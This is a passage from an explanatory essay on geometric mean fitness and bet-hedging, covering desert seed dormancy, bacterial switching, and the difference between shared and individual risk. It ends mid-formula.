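# Geometric mean fitness, bet-hedging and the asymmetry between losses and gains

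## Why one zero ends a process that grows by multiplication

Geometric mean fitness measures how well a lineage does over many generations when some are good and others bad. Biologists use it because reproduction multiplies. A bad generation reduces the size of every later one, and a generation without survivors ends the lineage, however good the later years are. A lineage can therefore do better in the long run by accepting a slightly lower average in exchange for less variation, which biologists call bet-hedging. The same arithmetic applies to money that an investor keeps reinvesting.

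Some writers argue that because a bad event can end a lineage and no good event can secure one forever, evolution should have made animals respond more strongly to bad events than to good ones, and perhaps made pain outweigh pleasure. The mathematics at the start of this argument is sound and fairly simple, but reaching a conclusion about feelings takes several further steps, each of which can fail separately.

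### Two averages

In biology, fitness is success at leaving descendants. In *Evolutionary bet-hedging reconsidered*, Yasui (2022) measures an individual's fitness by the number of its offspring that survive to maturity. The corresponding measure for a lineage, which here means all the carriers of one inherited strategy, is its growth factor, the number that multiplies its size in one generation. A factor of 2 doubles the lineage, 1 leaves its size unchanged, and 0 ends it.

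The arithmetic mean of n growth factors is their sum divided by n. The geometric mean is the nth root of their product, which is the constant factor that would have brought the lineage to the same final size. Stearns (2000), in *Daniel Bernoulli (1738)*, compares a lineage whose growth factors alternate between 2 and 3 with one whose factors alternate between 1 and 4. Both have an arithmetic mean of 2.5, but their geometric means are 2.449 and 2. After six generations, the steadier lineage has 216 descendants for every founder and the more variable one has 64.

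Suppose three mothers with the same strategy raise seven, ten and no offspring in one generation. Yasui uses the arithmetic mean, 5.67, because their offspring add up, and the two successful mothers compensate for the third. Growth factors multiply across generations, so if a lineage's factors in three successive generations are 6.585, 100 and 0, the geometric mean is zero and the lineage is extinct, even though it grew a hundredfold in the second generation. One animal's death therefore does not reduce its lineage's growth factor to zero as long as the risk is individual (drawn separately for each member) and not shared (striking all of them at once).

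The arithmetic mean can suggest growth when the geometric mean shows decline. Lacoste, Rivoire and Tourigny (2023), in *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty*, consider a population that in each generation either doubles or shrinks to a third of its size, with equal chance. The arithmetic mean of 2 and 1/3 is 7/6, or about 1.17, but the geometric mean is the square root of 2/3, or about 0.82. After ten good and ten bad generations, the population is about 0.017 times its starting size. Over the same 20 generations, a population with a steady growth factor of 1.1, which is lower than 7/6, grows to 6.7 times its starting size.

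Logarithms explain why the geometric mean is the better guide here. Write A₁, A₂, … for the growth factors. The population after t generations is its starting size times A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₜ, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum:

ln(final size) = ln(starting size) + ln A₁ + ln A₂ + … + ln Aₜ

By the law of large numbers, the sum of many independent draws is proportionally very close to the number of draws times their average. The population therefore typically changes by a factor of about e raised to the power t × (average of ln A), which is the geometric mean raised to the power t. In the example, the population shrinks because the average logarithm is negative: ½ ln(2/3), or about −0.20.

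The arithmetic mean correctly describes the average across many such populations, each with independent luck. After 20 generations, their average size would be (7/6)²⁰, or about 22 times the starting size. But hardly any of them would be near that size. Only about 13 percent would be larger than when they began, and the 0.6 percent with sixteen or more doublings would hold about 85 percent of all the organisms. This is what Lacoste and his co-authors mean when they write that very rare events dominate the arithmetic mean.

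However, Stearns cites a warning by the economist Paul Samuelson that where variance is low and bad generations are far apart, a riskier strategy may outcompete a careful one for hundreds or even thousands of generations before the strategy with the higher geometric mean prevails.

### What variation costs

A common shortcut puts a price on variability. Starrfelt and Kokko (2012), in *Bet-hedging*, derive it as follows. Let μ be the arithmetic mean of the growth factors and σ² their variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Write the factor in a given generation as μ + δ, where δ is that generation's deviation. Then

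ln(μ + δ) = ln μ + ln(1 + δ/μ) ≈ ln μ + δ/μ − δ²/(2μ²)

The last step uses the first two terms of the standard series for ln(1 + x). Now average over generations. The deviations cancel, so the middle term vanishes, while δ² averages to σ². That leaves an average logarithm of about ln μ − σ²/(2μ²). Undoing the logarithm, again for small deviations, gives

geometric mean ≈ μ − σ²/(2μ)

Variance in fitness therefore reduces a lineage's growth in proportion to the variance, and the reduction is larger when mean fitness is low. For Stearns's steady series the formula gives 2.45, which is almost exactly right. For the series that swings between 1 and 4 it gives 2.05, while the true value is 2.

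The formula works well on ordinary financial data. Stearns reports that Young and Trent (1969), in *Geometric Mean Approximations of Individual Security and Portfolio Performance*, tried five approximations of this kind on 233 series of stock values and found errors far below 1 percent. But stock values over 60 periods rarely include a wipeout, and the formula is inaccurate when losses are large, because variance counts a windfall and a disaster of the same size alike. Suppose one lineage grows by a factor of 1.1 in nine generations out of ten and falls to a tenth in the other, while a second has a factor of 0.9 in nine generations out of ten and 1.9 in the other. Both have a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.09, so the formula gives 0.955 for both. The true geometric means are 0.87 for the lineage with the rare disaster and 0.97 for the lineage with the rare windfall. Young and Trent show that,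 for a given mean and variance, the geometric mean generally rises with skewness (a longer tail on the side of the gains) and falls with kurtosis (heavier tails on both sides).

The formula for approximating the geometric mean fails completely when one generation's growth factor is zero. For a lineage that grows by half in 99 generations out of 100 and dies out in the remaining one, it gives about 1.48, but the true value is 0.

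### Losses and gains on a logarithmic scale

The same logarithms show that a loss has a larger effect than a gain of the same percentage. Increasing a quantity by half adds ln 1.5, about 0.41, to its logarithm, while cutting it by half subtracts about 0.69. The gap widens quickly as the percentage increases.

| Size of the change | Logarithm added by the gain | Logarithm removed by the loss | Loss-to-gain ratio | Gain needed to undo the loss |
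|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.095 | 0.105 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 50% | 0.405 | 0.693 | 1.7 | 100% |
| 90% | 0.642 | 2.303 | 3.6 | 900% |
| 100% | 0.693 | unbounded | unbounded | none is enough |

The asymmetry nearly disappears for small changes; at 1 percent, the ratio is 1.01. How much more a loss counts than a gain therefore depends on the fraction of the whole at stake.

A lineage that loses 99 percent of its members can return to its old size in about 49 generations if it grows by a steady factor of 1.1, but after a loss of 100 percent, as in the last row, nothing is left to multiply. A loss is absorbing if the process cannot resume after it, as with the extinction of a lineage, the death of an animal or the bankruptcy of a gambler. *Non-genetic variability* (Levien, Min and colleagues, 2020) describes a gambler who wins more often than not, bets everything every time and doubles the money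 with each win. With a 60 percent chance of winning, the gambler's average wealth grows by a fifth per round. However, the chance of still having any money after 20 rounds is about 1 in 27,000, and ruin is certain if the betting never stops.

A lineage can also reach zero without ever having a growth factor of zero, because organisms come in whole numbers. A population of 50 animals that is equally likely to double or fall to a third each generation will typically amount to less than one animal after 20 generations.

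### What counts as bet-hedging

Bet-hedging means accepting a lower arithmetic mean fitness in return for a higher geometric mean fitness. Starrfelt and Kokko illustrate it with an annual plant in a place where wet and dry years are equally likely. A wet-year specialist has a fitness of 1 in wet years and 0.6 in dry ones, so its arithmetic mean is 0.8 and its geometric mean is 0.775. A generalist has a fitness of 0.785 every year, and it will replace the specialist despite its lower arithmetic mean because its geometric mean is higher.

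The strict definition of bet-hedging reasonably requires a parent to give up some expected offspring in return for a less variable result. For example, a mother with two eggs might lay them in the same nest or in separate nests, where each nest floods half the time, independently of the others. Separate nests make her result less variable, but she can expect one surviving offspring either way. She gives nothing up, so she isn't hedging under the strict definition. In a large population she also gains little, because other mothers' lucky nests offset the unlucky ones.

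Yasui thinks this definition is too narrow and would count any strategy that avoids extinction by raising the geometric mean. For example, suppose one strategy has growth factors of 10, 15 and 1 over three generations, and another has 9, 9 and 7. The second has a lower arithmetic mean (8.33 against 8.67) but a higher geometric mean (8.28 against 5.31), so it qualifies as bet-hedging. If its 7 were a 9, both of its means would be higher than the first strategy's and it would no longer qualify, even though it would avoid extinction in the same way. Yasui adds that a hedging genotype may reduce arithmetic mean fitness without the reduction appearing in measured offspring numbers, for instance when the hedging animals happen to live in good conditions.

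The strict definition of bet-hedging is more useful for the question of caution, because plenty of careful behavior raises average success in the ordinary sense. *Short-term insurance versus long-term bet-hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* (Haaland, Wright and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a small bird in winter, which stores extra fat when the temperature or food supply is uncertain. Being slightly too heavy makes the bird somewhat easier to catch, but being slightly too light can mean freezing overnight, so a margin of fat raises its expected success within its own lifetime. The paper calls this insurance and distinguishes it from bet-hedging. An observer can't tell from the bird's caution alone whether insurance or bet-hedging produced it.

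### From merchants to mutants

The geometric mean was a tool for gamblers and merchants long before biologists used it. The earliest use that Stearns could find is in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* by the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, published in Latin in 1738 and in English in 1954. Bernoulli valued a gamble by adding each possible gain to the gambler's existing fortune and taking the geometric mean of the results. By this rule, a player with 100 ducats who stakes 50 on a fair coin holds a position worth √(50 × 150), or just under 87 ducats, so the bet leaves the player about 13 ducats worse off. For a player with 200 ducats, the same stake means a loss of only about 6. Bernoulli wrote that anyone who stakes an entire fortune is a simpleton, however large the possible prize.

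One of Bernoulli's examples is a bet-hedge in the strict sense. A merchant expects a cargo worth 10,000 rubles by a route on which five ships in a hundred sink, and he can insure it for 800 rubles. On average, the policy loses him 300 rubles. Bernoulli calculated that the merchant should still buy it if his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles, and decline it if he is richer.

Bernoulli based the rule on the usefulness of money rather than on long-run growth. He assumed that a small gain is useful to a person in inverse proportion to what that person already owns, and the logarithm follows from this even for a single bet that is never repeated. The same formula can therefore be justified either by how quantities multiply or by what wealth is worth to its owner. Bernoulli also quotes a letter of 1728 in which the mathematician Gabriel Cramer proposed that the fair price of a gamble is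 the sum whose loss would cause as much pain as the hoped-for gain would bring pleasure.

Cohen (1966), in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment*, calculated what fraction of an annual plant's seeds should germinate each year to maximize the plant's long-term growth rate. Lewontin and Cohen (1969), in *On population growth in a randomly varying environment*, described the paradox that a population's expected size can grow without limit while its probability of extinction approaches one. In 1974 John Gillespie modeled how selection can reduce the variance in offspring number, and observed that having many offspring in a good year does not make up for having few in a bad one. Philippi and Seger (1989), in *Hedging one's evolutionary bets, revisited*, trace the name "bet-hedging" to Montgomery Slatkin's commentary on Gillespie's model.

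### Growth, behavior and feeling

It is easy to slide between three claims here, all of which people express by saying that losses count for more than gains.

The asymmetry in growth shown in the table above is a property of multiplication. It holds for seeds and bank balances as much as for animals, and it doesn't require a mind.

An organism behaves asymmetrically when it accepts a lower average outcome to avoid bad ones. Economists distinguish two forms of this asymmetry. Risk aversion is preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. Loss aversion is giving a loss more weight than an equal gain, with both measured from a reference point. Bernoulli's gamblers are risk averse but have no reference point, because they consider only their total fortune.

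An asymmetry in feeling would be a difference in how strongly an animal feels an unpleasant experience compared with a pleasant one, apart from what either makes it do.

To get from growth to behavior, one has to show that the danger brings the whole lineage near zero and that caution, unlike the winter bird's fat, lowers average fitness. Getting from behavior to motivation is a further step, because a seed that lies dormant through a good year is hedging but wants nothing. Sinn (2003), in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, offers a proof that a population choosing by the logarithm of its payoffs will almost certainly displace, in relative numbers, a population with any other preference under risk. But a preference in this sense is a rule that fits an organism's choices, and different inner workings could produce the same choices. The step from motivation to felt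 intensity is the hardest to check. An animal that works twice as hard to escape a predator as to reach food might feel fear twice as strongly as hunger, or it might feel both equally, with fear having twice the effect on its behavior.

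## How desert seeds and bacteria spread risk

Annual plants in deserts fit the assumptions behind geometric mean fitness unusually well. A drought can kill every seedling in an area at once, so the risk is shared. A plant that lives for a single season cannot reproduce in a later one, so its only reserve is the seed already in the soil. In many desert annuals, some of that seed stays dormant even when conditions are favorable. Cohen's 1966 model explains how this dormancy can benefit the plant in the long run, even though it means fewer offspring in good years.

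### Cohen's seed model

In *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment*, a seed either germinates, and yields new seeds in numbers that depend on the year, or lies dormant in the soil, where it may die. The simplest version has two kinds of year. Good years come with probability p, and each germinating seed then yields Y new ones. In bad years germinating seeds yield nothing. A fraction g of the seeds germinates every year, a dormant seed survives to the next year with probability s, and nothing tells the seeds which kind of year is coming. The lineage's growth factor is then

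good year: gY + (1 − g)s

bad year: (1 − g)s

The geometric mean is highest where the average logarithm is highest, so the quantity to maximize is

L(g) = p ln[gY + (1 − g)s] + (1 − p) ln[(1 − g)s]

Setting the derivative to zero gives

p(Y − s)/[gY + (1 − g)s] = (1 − p)/(1 − g)

The left side is the benefit of germinating slightly more seeds, which comes in good years. The right side is the cost, which comes in bad years and grows without limit as g approaches 1. Solving for g gives the best fraction:

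g* = p − (1 − p)s/(Y − s)

(If pY is less than s, the formula gives a negative number. Germination then loses more than it gains, and the slowest decline comes from germinating nothing.)

Suppose that Y is 10, s is 0.9 and p is 0.7. The best fraction is then about 0.67.

| Fraction germinating | Growth factor in a good year | Growth factor in a bad year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
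| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 5.45 | 0.45 | 3.95 | 2.58 |
| 0.67 | 7.00 | 0.30 | 4.99 | 2.71 |
| 0.90 | 9.09 | 0.09 | 6.39 | 2.28 |
| 0.99 | 9.91 | 0.009 | 6.94 | 1.21 |
| 1 | 10.00 | 0 | 7.00 | 0 |

The best strategy has a lower arithmetic mean than germinating every seed (about 5 instead of 7) but a higher geometric mean (about 2.7 instead of 0). Over seven good years and three bad ones, in any order, a lineage that hedges this way grows about 21,500-fold. A lineage that germinates all its seeds dies out in the first bad year, and it has a less than 3 percent chance of avoiding one for ten years. Rees (1994) points out that a plant whose seeds never germinate also dies out, because the seeds die in the soil.

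Most of the benefit comes from the first few dormant seeds. Holding back one seed in a hundred turns certain extinction into growth of about 21 percent a year.

When the yield Y is large, the second term of the formula nearly vanishes and g* is close to p. A plant in a place where 70 percent of years are good should therefore germinate about 70 percent of its seed. (The formula has the same form as the Kelly rule, which tells a gambler what share of a fortune to stake on a repeated bet.)

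The model can also show how bad a bad year has to be before dormancy pays. Let germinating seeds yield b seeds each in a bad year instead of none. Holding seed back then raises the geometric mean only if

s × [p/Y + (1 − p)/b] > 1

With the numbers above, b has to be below about 0.29. If a drought still leaves one seed for every three that germinated, the lineage does best by germinating everything, even though every drought then cuts it by two thirds. So in this model, even quite severe bad years don't favor caution unless they come close to total failure.

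A seed that germinates leaves seven seeds on average by the next year. A dormant seed leaves an average of 0.9, since it produces no new seeds and has a 90% chance of surviving. A dormant seed therefore leaves fewer seeds on average after one year, and the advantage of dormancy appears only over several years, across the whole lineage.

### Steady individuals and mixed offspring

Bet-hedging can take two forms, which Calvo, Muñoz and Galla (2024) call conservative and diversifying in *Navigating Uncertainty* (many biologists write "diversified"). In conservative bet-hedging, every member of the lineage has the same phenotype (observable form and behavior), which does tolerably well in all conditions. An example is Starrfelt and Kokko's generalist plant, which has a fitness of 0.785 in both wet and dry years. In diversified bet-hedging, the lineage splits into two or more phenotypes that suit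 different conditions, so its overall fitness varies less than the fitness of the individual phenotypes. Cohen's seeds are an example, since some germinate and depend entirely on the current year's conditions while others stay dormant.

*Geometric-Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long-Term Survival Probability* (Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito, 2025) revisits Philippi and Seger's numerical example of mixing two specialists. Good and bad years are equally likely. A good-year specialist has a growth factor of 1 in good years and 0.58 in bad ones, while a bad-year specialist has 0.6 in good years and 1 in bad ones. A genotype (an organism's inherited makeup) that produces equal numbers of each has a factor of 0.8 in good years and 0.79 in bad ones. Its arithmetic mean of 0.795 is slightly below the bad-year specialist's 0.8, but its geometric mean, also 0.795, is higher than the specialists' 0.76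 and 0.77.

### Desert plants in the field

Cohen's model predicts that the more a plant's success varies from year to year, the smaller the fraction of its seed that should germinate. Ecologists have tested this on annual plants on Tumamoc Hill in Tucson, Arizona. The Desert Laboratory's *Bet Hedging with Seed Banks* summarizes 21 years of records from the site. Rainfall in the growing season drives the year-to-year variation in the plants' reproduction, and some species are much more sensitive to it than others. Lawrence Venable reported in *Bet hedging in a guild of desert annuals* (2007) that the more sensitive species germinate a smaller fraction of their seed.

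A comparison between species leaves room for other explanations, because species that differ in their response to rain also differ in other ways that could affect germination. In *Bet hedging in desert winter annual plants*, Gremer and Venable (2014) therefore put long-term records for 12 species into population models to predict what fraction of each species' seeds should germinate. Delayed germination met the criteria for bet-hedging in all 12, but the predicted fractions matched the observed ones only in models that included crowding, which the simple model above leaves out. A seed that waits may also escape competition from its neighbors, so it can benefit from waiting even without drought. The field data support bet-hedging in these plants, but they don't support Cohen's formula as a complete account of how much seed stays in the ground.

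Seeds from wild plants also differ genetically, so a mixture of early and late seeds might simply be a mixture of genotypes. But in thale cress (*Arabidopsis*), a small weed common in laboratories, genetically identical seeds from one batch germinate at different times. Abley, Goswami and Locke (2024), in *Bet-hedging and variability in plant development*, show how this variation could hedge against unpredictable lethal stresses. Biologists know a good deal about what controls dormancy in general, but relatively little about what makes identical seeds differ.

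Andrew Simons (2011), in *Modes of response to environmental change and the elusive empirical evidence for bet hedging*, collected more than 100 studies of plausible bet-hedging traits in 16 phyla (the broad divisions of living things) and sorted them by the strength of evidence they could provide. Most fell into the weaker categories. One reason, according to Viney and Reece (2013) in *Adaptive noise*, is that a rigorous proof requires measuring fitness over many generations, which few researchers can do. Variety among genetically identical organisms is weak evidence of bet-hedging by itself, because it can also arise as a division of labor in a perfectly stable environment, as Tal and Tran (2020) note in *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited*.

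So bet-hedging looks common, but well-demonstrated cases are scarce, and desert annuals are among the best of them.

### Bacteria that evolved a random switch

Microbes reproduce fast enough for researchers to watch hedging evolve. Rainey, Beaumont and colleagues (2011) describe their group's 2009 experiment in *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria*. They designed it to imitate what happens to bacteria inside a host, where the immune system learns to recognize and destroy the common type, and a rare type it didn't recognize refounds the population.

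The team started 12 separate lines of *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that forms smooth colonies and doesn't visibly switch between forms. Each line grew for three days in still broth. The team then spread the cells on plates, discarded every colony that looked like the founding type, and picked one colony of the most common new type to start the next round. That round used shaken broth and ended with the same selection step, and the two conditions kept alternating. Any line that produced no new type could not continue, so the founding type in effect had a fitness of zero at each transfer.

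In two of the 12 lines, cells appeared in the ninth round that switched at random between two forms, with and without a thick outer capsule, without needing a new mutation each time. Either form gave rise to a mixture of both. The team found nine mutations in one of these lines, one for each change of type. The last was enough by itself to cause switching, even when the researchers put it into the original strain. It changed one of the 6.7 million letters in the bacterium's DNA, according to Leiden University's *Bacteria evolve gambling behaviour* (2009).

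The experiment is an impressive demonstration of how little it takes to build a hedge, but it is weaker evidence that selection will sacrifice average success for steadiness. In Cohen's model, bad years come at random, and germinating every seed gives the highest average. In the experiment, the founding type scored zero at every transfer, so a cell line that never changed had an arithmetic mean of zero, and a switcher beat it on both the arithmetic and the geometric mean. Rainey and his co-authors also explain that starting each round from a single colony removed the disadvantage of producing badly adapted cells, and they acknowledge that the experiment alone can't prove which of its features made switching evolve.

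In mathematical simulations by Libby and Rainey, a rare switching type could invade and replace a population of non-switchers even when switching slowed its growth. The result held when they relaxed the exclusion rule and varied the bottleneck's size. The alternative forms helped because they differed from the form that selection had just removed, even if they didn't suit the environment well.

Natural examples look more like Cohen's seeds. According to the review *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals*, about one cell in a million in a fast-growing population of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is a "persister" that doesn't grow. An antibiotic that kills the growing cells can leave persisters alive to restart the population. The state isn't inherited, since a culture grown from one persister contains the same small share of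 persisters as any other. Rainey and his co-authors find the case for adaptation compelling here because the best rate of switching depends on how often the environment changes. This link between switching and environmental change is stronger evidence of adaptation than variety alone.

Newer candidates include an alga and yeast. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bet hedging in a unicellular microalga*, report that genetically identical cells of the alga *Haematococcus pluvialis* split reversibly into mobile and non-mobile forms. When conditions worsen for yeast, some cells resume growth after a variable delay, while others stay arrested until conditions improve. George, Wingreen and Reddy (2025), in *Phenotypic heterogeneity in lag reflects an evolutionarily stable bet-hedging strategy*, calculate that a mixture of the two responses maximizes long-term growth over a wide range of assumptions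 about how much cells give up to recover faster. Their model shows that the mixture would benefit yeast in the wild if its assumptions hold there.

Viney and Reece also review a more direct comparison in yeast, between strains that differed in how much a gene's expression varied from cell to cell. The more variable strain did better at high concentrations of an antibiotic, but other conditions favored the less variable one. Variation helps against some dangers and is a disadvantage otherwise, which is roughly what the theory requires.

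### A high geometric mean does not guarantee survival

Geometric mean fitness is not quite a measure of a lineage's chance of surviving, though biologists often treat it as one. Okabe and colleagues simulated populations that start with 100 individuals and, like real ones, contain only whole organisms. In one comparison, good and bad generations were equally likely, and the three populations had good and bad growth factors of 0.8 and 0.75, 1 and 0.6, and 1.2 and 0.5. All three have a geometric mean of about 0.775, but after about 15 generations the most variable population was the most likely to still be alive.

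This result occurs because all three populations are doomed. A steady loss of about 22 percent per generation reduces 100 individuals to one in 18 generations, with little chance of lasting longer. A population that sometimes grows by a fifth can last longer if it gets a run of good luck. The same thing happened in the example of the two specialists. The mixed strategy had the higher survival rate for the first 30 generations, but after 40 the bad-year specialist was ahead. The difference was so small that it took a million simulated populations to detect.

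Okabe and Yoshimura (2022), in *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty*, show that a lineage's chance of falling below some minimum size after a long time depends on the average logarithm of its growth factors divided by the standard deviation of those logarithms. When the average logarithm is positive, meaning the lineage grows on average, more variation lowers this ratio and makes extinction more likely, but when it is negative, more variation raises the ratio toward zero and delays extinction.

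In one model, a cabbage butterfly can lay eggs in a rich habitat, where grazing animals sometimes destroy nearly everything, or in a poor but safe one. The growth factor in the rich habitat is 5 with probability 2/3 and 0.005 with probability 1/3, while in the poor habitat it is always 0.7. Laying every egg in the rich habitat gives the highest arithmetic mean, about 3.3, but a geometric mean of only 0.5. Laying 62 percent of the eggs there gives the highest geometric mean, about 1.45. The best long-run chance of survival comes from the more cautious strategy of laying only 41 percent there, although this lowers the geometric mean to about 1.36.

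Okabe and Yoshimura deliberately leave out competition between genotypes, so their model doesn't show which of the two butterflies evolution would produce. Where genotypes compete for the same ground, the butterfly with the higher geometric mean gains about 7 percent per generation on the safer one, and could crowd it out long before either is in danger of extinction. Tal and Tran offer some support for this with a model of two competing lineages, in which a lineage succeeds if it outgrows its rival by a set date without first falling below an extinction threshold. If the extinction risk is low, the strategy with the highest geometric mean is the only one that is the best reply to itself, whatever the date. But against a rival with a different strategy, the best reply depends on the rival and the date. The geometric mean is therefore a good guide to which strategy such a contest settles on,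 but a less reliable guide to which lineage wins before then.

### Rare windfalls and rare disasters

A strain with more variable growth can have a higher geometric mean, so the common description of bet-hedging as reducing variance can mislead. Suppose one strain of plant has a growth factor of 2.2 in nine years out of ten and 0.2 in the tenth, while another has 1.6 in nine years and 5.6 in the tenth. Both have an arithmetic mean of 2, and the second has four times the variance. Yet the second has the higher geometric mean, 1.81 against 1.73, because its unusual year is a very good one, which makes its skewness positive. A lineage therefore gains by avoiding very bad years but can lose if it also avoids unusually good ones.

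Skew can also work the other way when variation affects something other than the number of offspring. Calvo and his co-authors model a single mutant in a population of fixed size, where the environment alters the mutant's payoff (an immediate benefit such as food). The mutant's chance of replacing a rival rises with its payoff along an S-shaped curve. If the environment changes many times per generation and its two states are equally common, the variance of the payoff has no effect on whether the mutant does better than chance. If the states are not equally common, the mutant does better than its average payoff suggests when it has frequent small advantages and rare large setbacks, because the curve flattens at the bottom and a disastrous payoff reduces its chance of replacing a rival only slightly more than a poor one does. In this model, no rare setback reduces the whole lineage to zero.

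Variation in payoff can be an advantage. Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2019), in *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*, consider cases where each additional unit of payoff adds more to fitness than the last, so gambling raises average fitness. In their simulations, a preference for variable payoffs evolved in environments where members of a lineage met different conditions at the same time, so bad luck didn't affect them all at once.

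The length of time matters even more. Suppose a shared catastrophe wipes out a lineage with probability 0.001 in each generation. The lineage's geometric mean fitness is zero, but it lasts 1,000 generations on average and has about a 90 percent chance of surviving the first 100. The geometric mean also can't distinguish between lineages that face this risk, since it is zero both for one that doubles in every ordinary generation and for one that barely grows. Strictly, it would be zero for Cohen's hedging plants too, since a fire or flood could presumably destroy the dormant seeds along with the seedlings.

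Now suppose that a mutation protects its carriers from the catastrophe but costs them 5 percent of their growth in every generation. Put equal numbers of protected and unprotected individuals in a habitat that holds 10,000. After about 180 generations, the expected number of protected individuals is below one, and there is an 84 percent chance that the catastrophe hasn't happened yet. The type with the incomparably better geometric mean has usually disappeared before its protection was any use. (In small populations chance can also reverse the ranking of two strategies whose geometric means are close.)

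A desert plant that faces a bad year three times in ten is in a very different position, because selection acts against the careless strategy almost at once. The irreversibility of death or extinction is therefore not enough for caution to evolve. The danger must also come often enough to remove the careless before they outbreed the careful, and caution must reduce reproduction in ordinary times by little enough that the careful last until then.

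### Hedging without a nervous system

Seeds and bacteria spread risk without a nervous system, and in the *Pseudomonas* experiment biologists know the mechanism fairly exactly. In *Bistability in a Metabolic Network*, Gallie, Libby and colleagues (2015) traced the switching between cells with and without a capsule to a mutation in *carB*, a gene for part of an enzyme that the cell needs to make pyrimidines, some of the building blocks of DNA. The mutation appears to weaken the enzyme and leave the cell with less UTP, a pyrimidine compound. Two chemical pathways use UTP, one to make DNA and the other to make the material of the capsule. Cells build a capsule when their pyrimidine levels are low and go without one when the levels are relatively high. Small random differences between genetically identical cells are enough to determine which of them build a capsule.

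The branch point already existed in the ancestral strain, and the mutation only brought cells close enough to it for chance to matter. Using a simple mathematical model of the pathway, Gallie and her co-authors confirmed that these parts are enough to produce switching. The mechanism does not represent danger or compare losses with gains.

No single cell is cautious. Each one has a capsule or lacks one, and if it has the wrong form at the next transfer, its line ends there. Likewise, any of Cohen's seeds that germinates takes the full risk of drought. The caution of a diversified hedge exists only in the proportions of the lineage, so no individual could feel it. Only conservative hedging would make each individual careful. If natural selection hedged temperament by diversifying, we would expect families to contain both bold and timid animals, rather than animals that all fear losses more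 than they welcome gains.

Okabe and Yoshimura draw a related contrast with finance. An investor decides how much growth to give up for safety, but in organisms natural selection sets that trade-off through differences in survival. Seeds and bacteria therefore show that the mathematics of growth doesn't lead directly to strong feelings about losses. The asymmetry between losses and gains fully applies to them, since their lineages can die out and guarding against that slows their growth. They evolved dormancy and a change in metabolism in response.

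Someone who thinks that the asymmetry made pain stronger than pleasure can reply that animals, unlike seeds, which have only one thing to do, must weigh a predator against a meal from one moment to the next, and that feelings of different strength might be how a brain does this. That could well be true, but it is a claim about how brains work, so it needs evidence from animals with brains.

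## When an animal's death counts as a zero for its lineage

An animal's death ends its own reproduction, but its lineage usually survives through other members. Whether the death counts as a zero, which would end the lineage's multiplication, depends on how many other members die at the same time from the same cause.

### One coin for everyone or one coin each

In *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, the philosopher Okasha (2011) compares two inherited ways of foraging. A safe forager always gets 5 units of food. A risky forager gets 9 units if no predator appears and 1 unit if it has to flee from one. These two outcomes are equally likely, and the predator never catches the forager. Each unit of food produces one offspring, so both types average 5 offspring.

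If a single coin toss in each generation decides the result for every risky forager, the risky type's growth factor is either 9 or 1, and its geometric mean is 3. After five good generations and five bad ones, it has grown about 59,000-fold, while the safe type has grown almost 10 million-fold. But if each risky forager has its own coin toss, about half of a large population gets 9 and the other half gets 1 in every generation. The risky type then grows by a factor of 5, like the safe type, and natural selection hardly favors either.

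Even with the shared coin, the expected number of risky foragers equals the number of safe ones in every generation. The safe type wins because its share of the population rises on average. If the two types start equally common, one good toss raises the risky type's share from 50 to 64 percent, and one bad toss cuts it to 17 percent.

The same contrast appears when a bad result means no offspring at all. Suppose each animal has an equal chance of leaving no offspring or four. If one coin toss per generation decides for all of them, the first bad result ends the lineage, so the lineage has a 1 in 1,024 chance of lasting ten generations. If each animal has its own independent toss, a large lineage doubles every generation, even though half of its members leave no offspring.

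Independence protects a lineage only if it has enough members. Let q be the chance that one founder's line eventually dies out. Half the time, the founder leaves no offspring. Otherwise it leaves four, and its line dies out only if all four of their lines do. So q = ½ + ½q⁴, which gives q ≈ 0.54. The chance that the lines of 20 founders all die out is q²⁰, or about 1 in 200,000.

A mutation that makes its carriers gamble in this way therefore dies out more than half the time if it begins in one animal, while a mutation for always leaving two offspring never does. Nearly all the risk of extinction comes in the first generation, since a founder that leaves four offspring has only a 9 percent chance of its line dying out later. The gambling lines that survive are, on average, about 2.2 times as large as the steady ones.

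### Averaging over animals, then over years

Okasha's example of a shared risk is a very harsh winter, which can kill a whole population. Predation is closer to individual risk, because one animal's encounter with a predator may be largely independent of another's. Most real dangers fall between these extremes.

The mathematician John McNamara in 1995 and the economist Robson (1996), in *A Biological Basis for Expected and Non-expected Utility*, worked out how to combine the two kinds of risk. For each possible state of the environment s, such as a mild or a hard winter, take the average number of offspring across all the carriers and call it r(s). Then take the logarithm of each r(s) and average the logarithms, using the probability p(s) of each state. Selection favors the type with the highest value of

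Σ p(s) ln r(s)

Individual luck cancels out in the first average, before the logarithm can penalize it. Only the differences between one year and another remain.

Suppose that predators kill 5 percent of the carriers each year before they breed, and that every survivor leaves two offspring. In one year out of ten, a hard winter also kills half of the animals that the predators have missed. Then r is 1.9 in an ordinary year and 0.95 in a hard one, and the criterion gives

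0.9 ln 1.9 + 0.1 ln 0.95 ≈ 0.573

which corresponds to a growth factor of 1.77. The predators lower growth by exactly 5 percent. The winters kill the same proportion of the animals exposed to them on average, but they lower growth by 6.7 percent. If the hard winters killed every carrier, the sum would be minus infinity however rare they were. Predators could have that effect only by catching every carrier in the same year.

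The criterion can favor a choice that looks worse for the individual animal. In an example of Robson's that Okasha discusses, all members of one type leave 9 offspring each or all leave 1, with equal probability. Each member of the other type has an independent, even chance of leaving 8.5 or 1. An individual that wants many offspring would do better with the first gamble, since 9 is more than 8.5 and the gambles are otherwise the same for it. But the second type has the higher long-run growth factor, 4.75 compared with 3.

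### What a shared death adds

McNamara, Dall and Houston (2025), in *Scales of risk and adaptive ‘dread’*, calculate how much more a death costs a lineage when others die with it. In their model, carriers reproduce at rate R and die from individual causes at rate M. Now and then a disaster kills a proportion p of all the carriers, which adds an average death rate of C per animal. The lineage's long-run growth rate is

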